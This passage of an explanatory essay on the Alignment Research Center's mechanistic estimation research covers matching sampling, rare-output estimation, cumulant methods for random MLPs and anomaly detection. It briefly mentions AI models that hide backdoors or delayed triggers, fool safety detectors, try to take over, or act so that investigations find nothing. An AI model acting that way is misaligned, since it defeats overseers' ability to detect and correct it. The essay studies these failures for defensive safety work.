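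If the scores had leaned strongly towards +1, the same estimate would have been badly wrong. ARC answers that such a pattern never occurs without a reason, and that an explanation could include that reason. Mathematicians and physicists mostly assume this in their work, but nobody has proved it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates never have to do worse than sampling. Let M_θ be a model with weights θ and the detector built in, so that its output is the number to average. It takes a random input x and a context c, which determines the particular question. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε. According to ARC's principle, every architecture has a G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves, such that G is mechanistic,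 takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the model, and satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The left-hand side is the estimator's average squared error. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets as much time as 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as their average.

The context c prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer. Somebody has to choose the explanation before c is drawn at random, and there are too many possible contexts to write down an answer for each.

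The argument for the principle is that anything sampling can detect must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation that identifies those ten bits lets G check all the combinations and get the exact answer. If G has time to check only 512 of them, it does just slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC conjectures only that estimates can match sampling in every case.

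Matching sampling would not help with rare catastrophes. If a failure has probability 10^−9 and G may take as long as a million runs, the formula allows a typical error of about 3 × 10^−8, roughly 32 times the probability itself, so an algorithm that always answered zero would pass. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every possible set of weights would do far better on trained networks, because they have much more structure to exploit. The programme's usefulness for safety depends on that expectation being correct, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

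A second version of the principle concerns finding the explanation. It holds that for any training procedure there is an explaining procedure that takes about as long. The explaining procedure would run alongside training and build the explanation as the network acquires structure. If it took exactly as long as training, making the model safe this way would double the computation needed to produce it, which ARC considers a small increase.

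### Rare outputs of small transformers

ARC's earlier experiments didn't use explanations of this kind. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) covers transformers with one, two and four layers. A randomly chosen token stood in for the catastrophe, and the task was to estimate how often the model would rank it first. Wu and Hilton used tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

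One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. The other approach extrapolated from the model's activations. Its best version split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

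Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and testers can't do that with the model that doesn't act until 2032. Extrapolation avoids the search, but it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this assumption tends to make rare outputs look more likely than they are. They also criticised the 2024 evaluation for adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Their alternative divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give one in a billion. This method generally beat the older extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted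 about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, so the less accurate method might be better for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Wide random networks

ARC's main result so far concerns simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of layers in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn at random from a bell curve. The task was to estimate a network's average output over such inputs, given its weights.

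An exact formula gives the average output of a single neuron. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), with both inputs drawn independently from the standard bell curve. The sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Estimating this average by sampling would take around 85,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

In later layers, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and neurons that share inputs are correlated. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe these values with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input, uses the weights to calculate those of the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches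 the output, without ever running the network on an input. It approximates each ReLU with a polynomial and ignores most cumulants above a chosen order K.

Correlations between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, but a neuron's correlation with itself does not. The algorithm therefore needs corrections for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When the researchers removed these corrections, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

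For a network of width n and a target squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times less. The proof has several conditions:

- The weights are random and independent, and the result holds on average over them.
- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.
- The target squared error is no larger than about 1/n².
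- The neurons use polynomials instead of ReLU, a restriction that the researchers think they could remove.

The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, since nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

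The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers estimated how often a value late in the network exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Sampling with that much computation is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million, and it beat every other method they tried until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

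This improves on sampling, but the rare event was an ordinary quantity taking an unusually large value, in a distribution close to a bell curve. A hidden trigger in a trained model could be very different.

### What is missing for trained networks

Hilton started with random networks because they have no learned structure to find, but an auditor of a trained model is looking for that structure. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) addresses this difference with an analogy to proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the new result is part of the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

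Depth may not be the main obstacle. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. L/n is about 0.016 for a network with four hidden layers of width 256. It would be about 0.012 for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers and 3,584 dimensions, if Gemma were a network of this type.

Training causes a more serious problem, because it can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low orders would miss them. The explanation would have to identify those cumulants. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last layer of weights. For these networks, the explanation is a set of tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network.

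Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, admits that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the tiny ones in its AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone. One commenter replied that their tool computes the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights, but they have kept the code private. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but again for random networks.

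Real inputs are also a problem, because nobody has a formula for the texts that people send to a chatbot. Winer would learn that distribution from samples but still apply the rule against extrapolation to the model, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the world's data to mislead them. This distinction seems fair for ordinary users, but not for attackers who choose their inputs.

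Christiano thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

### The detector and the estimate

Even a perfect estimate measures only how often the detector would raise an alarm. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in a million uses and the detector misses 1% of these catastrophes. Training might reduce the alarm rate to one in a trillion, but the missed catastrophes could still happen once in 100 million uses, and the estimate would not include them. A model cleverer than the detector might also learn to fool it.

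ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would make the detector robust enough that a model could fool it only deliberately, then find an explanation of why it normally returns 0. A second detector, A, would return 1 whenever C returned 0 for an unusual reason, and training would minimise

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]

Nobody knows how to build A, though this would be a good answer if someone did. Winer can't "even begin to articulate" how A would work, and reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it works on finding explanations at all.

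One commenter on Christiano's announcement doubted that any detector could tell whether a model's action serves people, because that depends on facts outside the model, such as what those people meant. Christiano had suggested to another commenter that a developer could estimate the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong to people who investigated it. That estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though nobody has defined "trying". The method would fail if the model could act so that an investigation found nothing. Christiano concedes this, and the problem of specifying what to look for remains largely unsolved.

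People would also have to trust an estimate whose reasoning they can't follow. The version of the principle that builds explanations during training comes with a guarantee of accuracy, so in theory they could rely on a proof about the method instead of reading its output. But the guarantee only covers average accuracy over training runs, so it could hold even if the estimate were badly wrong for a few of them.

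The explanation could also contain claims that the estimator cannot check, for example that training happened to select unusually unlucky weights. ARC thinks this is acceptable when the procedure that produces the explanation has tracked the training. Requiring the estimator to check every claim could multiply its running time by the number of weights.

ARC also proposes watching the training to deal with models whose weights hide their behavior, such as those with undetectable backdoors. This suits a developer who controls the whole process. It would help an outside auditor much less if they received only the finished weights, or a training record that someone may have falsified.

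### Coverage without brevity or readability

An estimate about rare behaviour must account for all the structure that could affect it. In the example with three independent conditions, a single overlooked common cause could make them occur together every time. The true failure rate would then be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate of 10^−18. Christiano therefore wants an "exhaustive fine-grained understanding", and as models grow he expects to use more computation rather than leave out learned detail.

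This coverage doesn't require the explanation to be shorter than the model. In the basic version of the algorithm for random networks, the third-order cumulants of one layer of width 256 fill a table of 16.8 million numbers, about 2.8 million of them distinct. An entire network of that width with four hidden layers has only 328,000 weights. A later version stores the table more compactly, but only to save computation.

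Compression may still be useful for finding structure, so the compression view could be right about how to look for explanations even if a successful explanation turned out to be as long as the network. One of ARC's ideas is to describe a trained network's weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which would compress them efficiently, though ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated. For a game-playing network trained only against itself, Winer suggests combining the short program that trained it with a series of longer programs that take less time to run.

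People don't have to understand the parts either. Harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole, so Winer wants parts that are simple enough to analyse and unable to "conspire", which Winer interprets as independence. A list of readable features doesn't include an analysis of how they interact or a reason to think they are independent.

Readers would learn less from such an explanation than from a circuit they could follow. Christiano expects that an explanation of a chess program would predict how often it wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. The explanation would predict a lower chance of winning in positions where the program was no longer playing to win, but readers would not learn chess from it.

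These estimates also lack the certainty of compact proofs, because they can be too high or too low. A compact proof assumes the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate, so its limit can't be too low, though it can be far too high, as it was for the network that finds the largest of four numbers.

An estimated rate of 10^−18 is also weaker than a claim that something never happens, because it applies to only one distribution of inputs and allows exceptions even there. ARC's answer is to keep searching for distributions on which the estimate rises, so its claims about a model would cover only the distributions it had searched.
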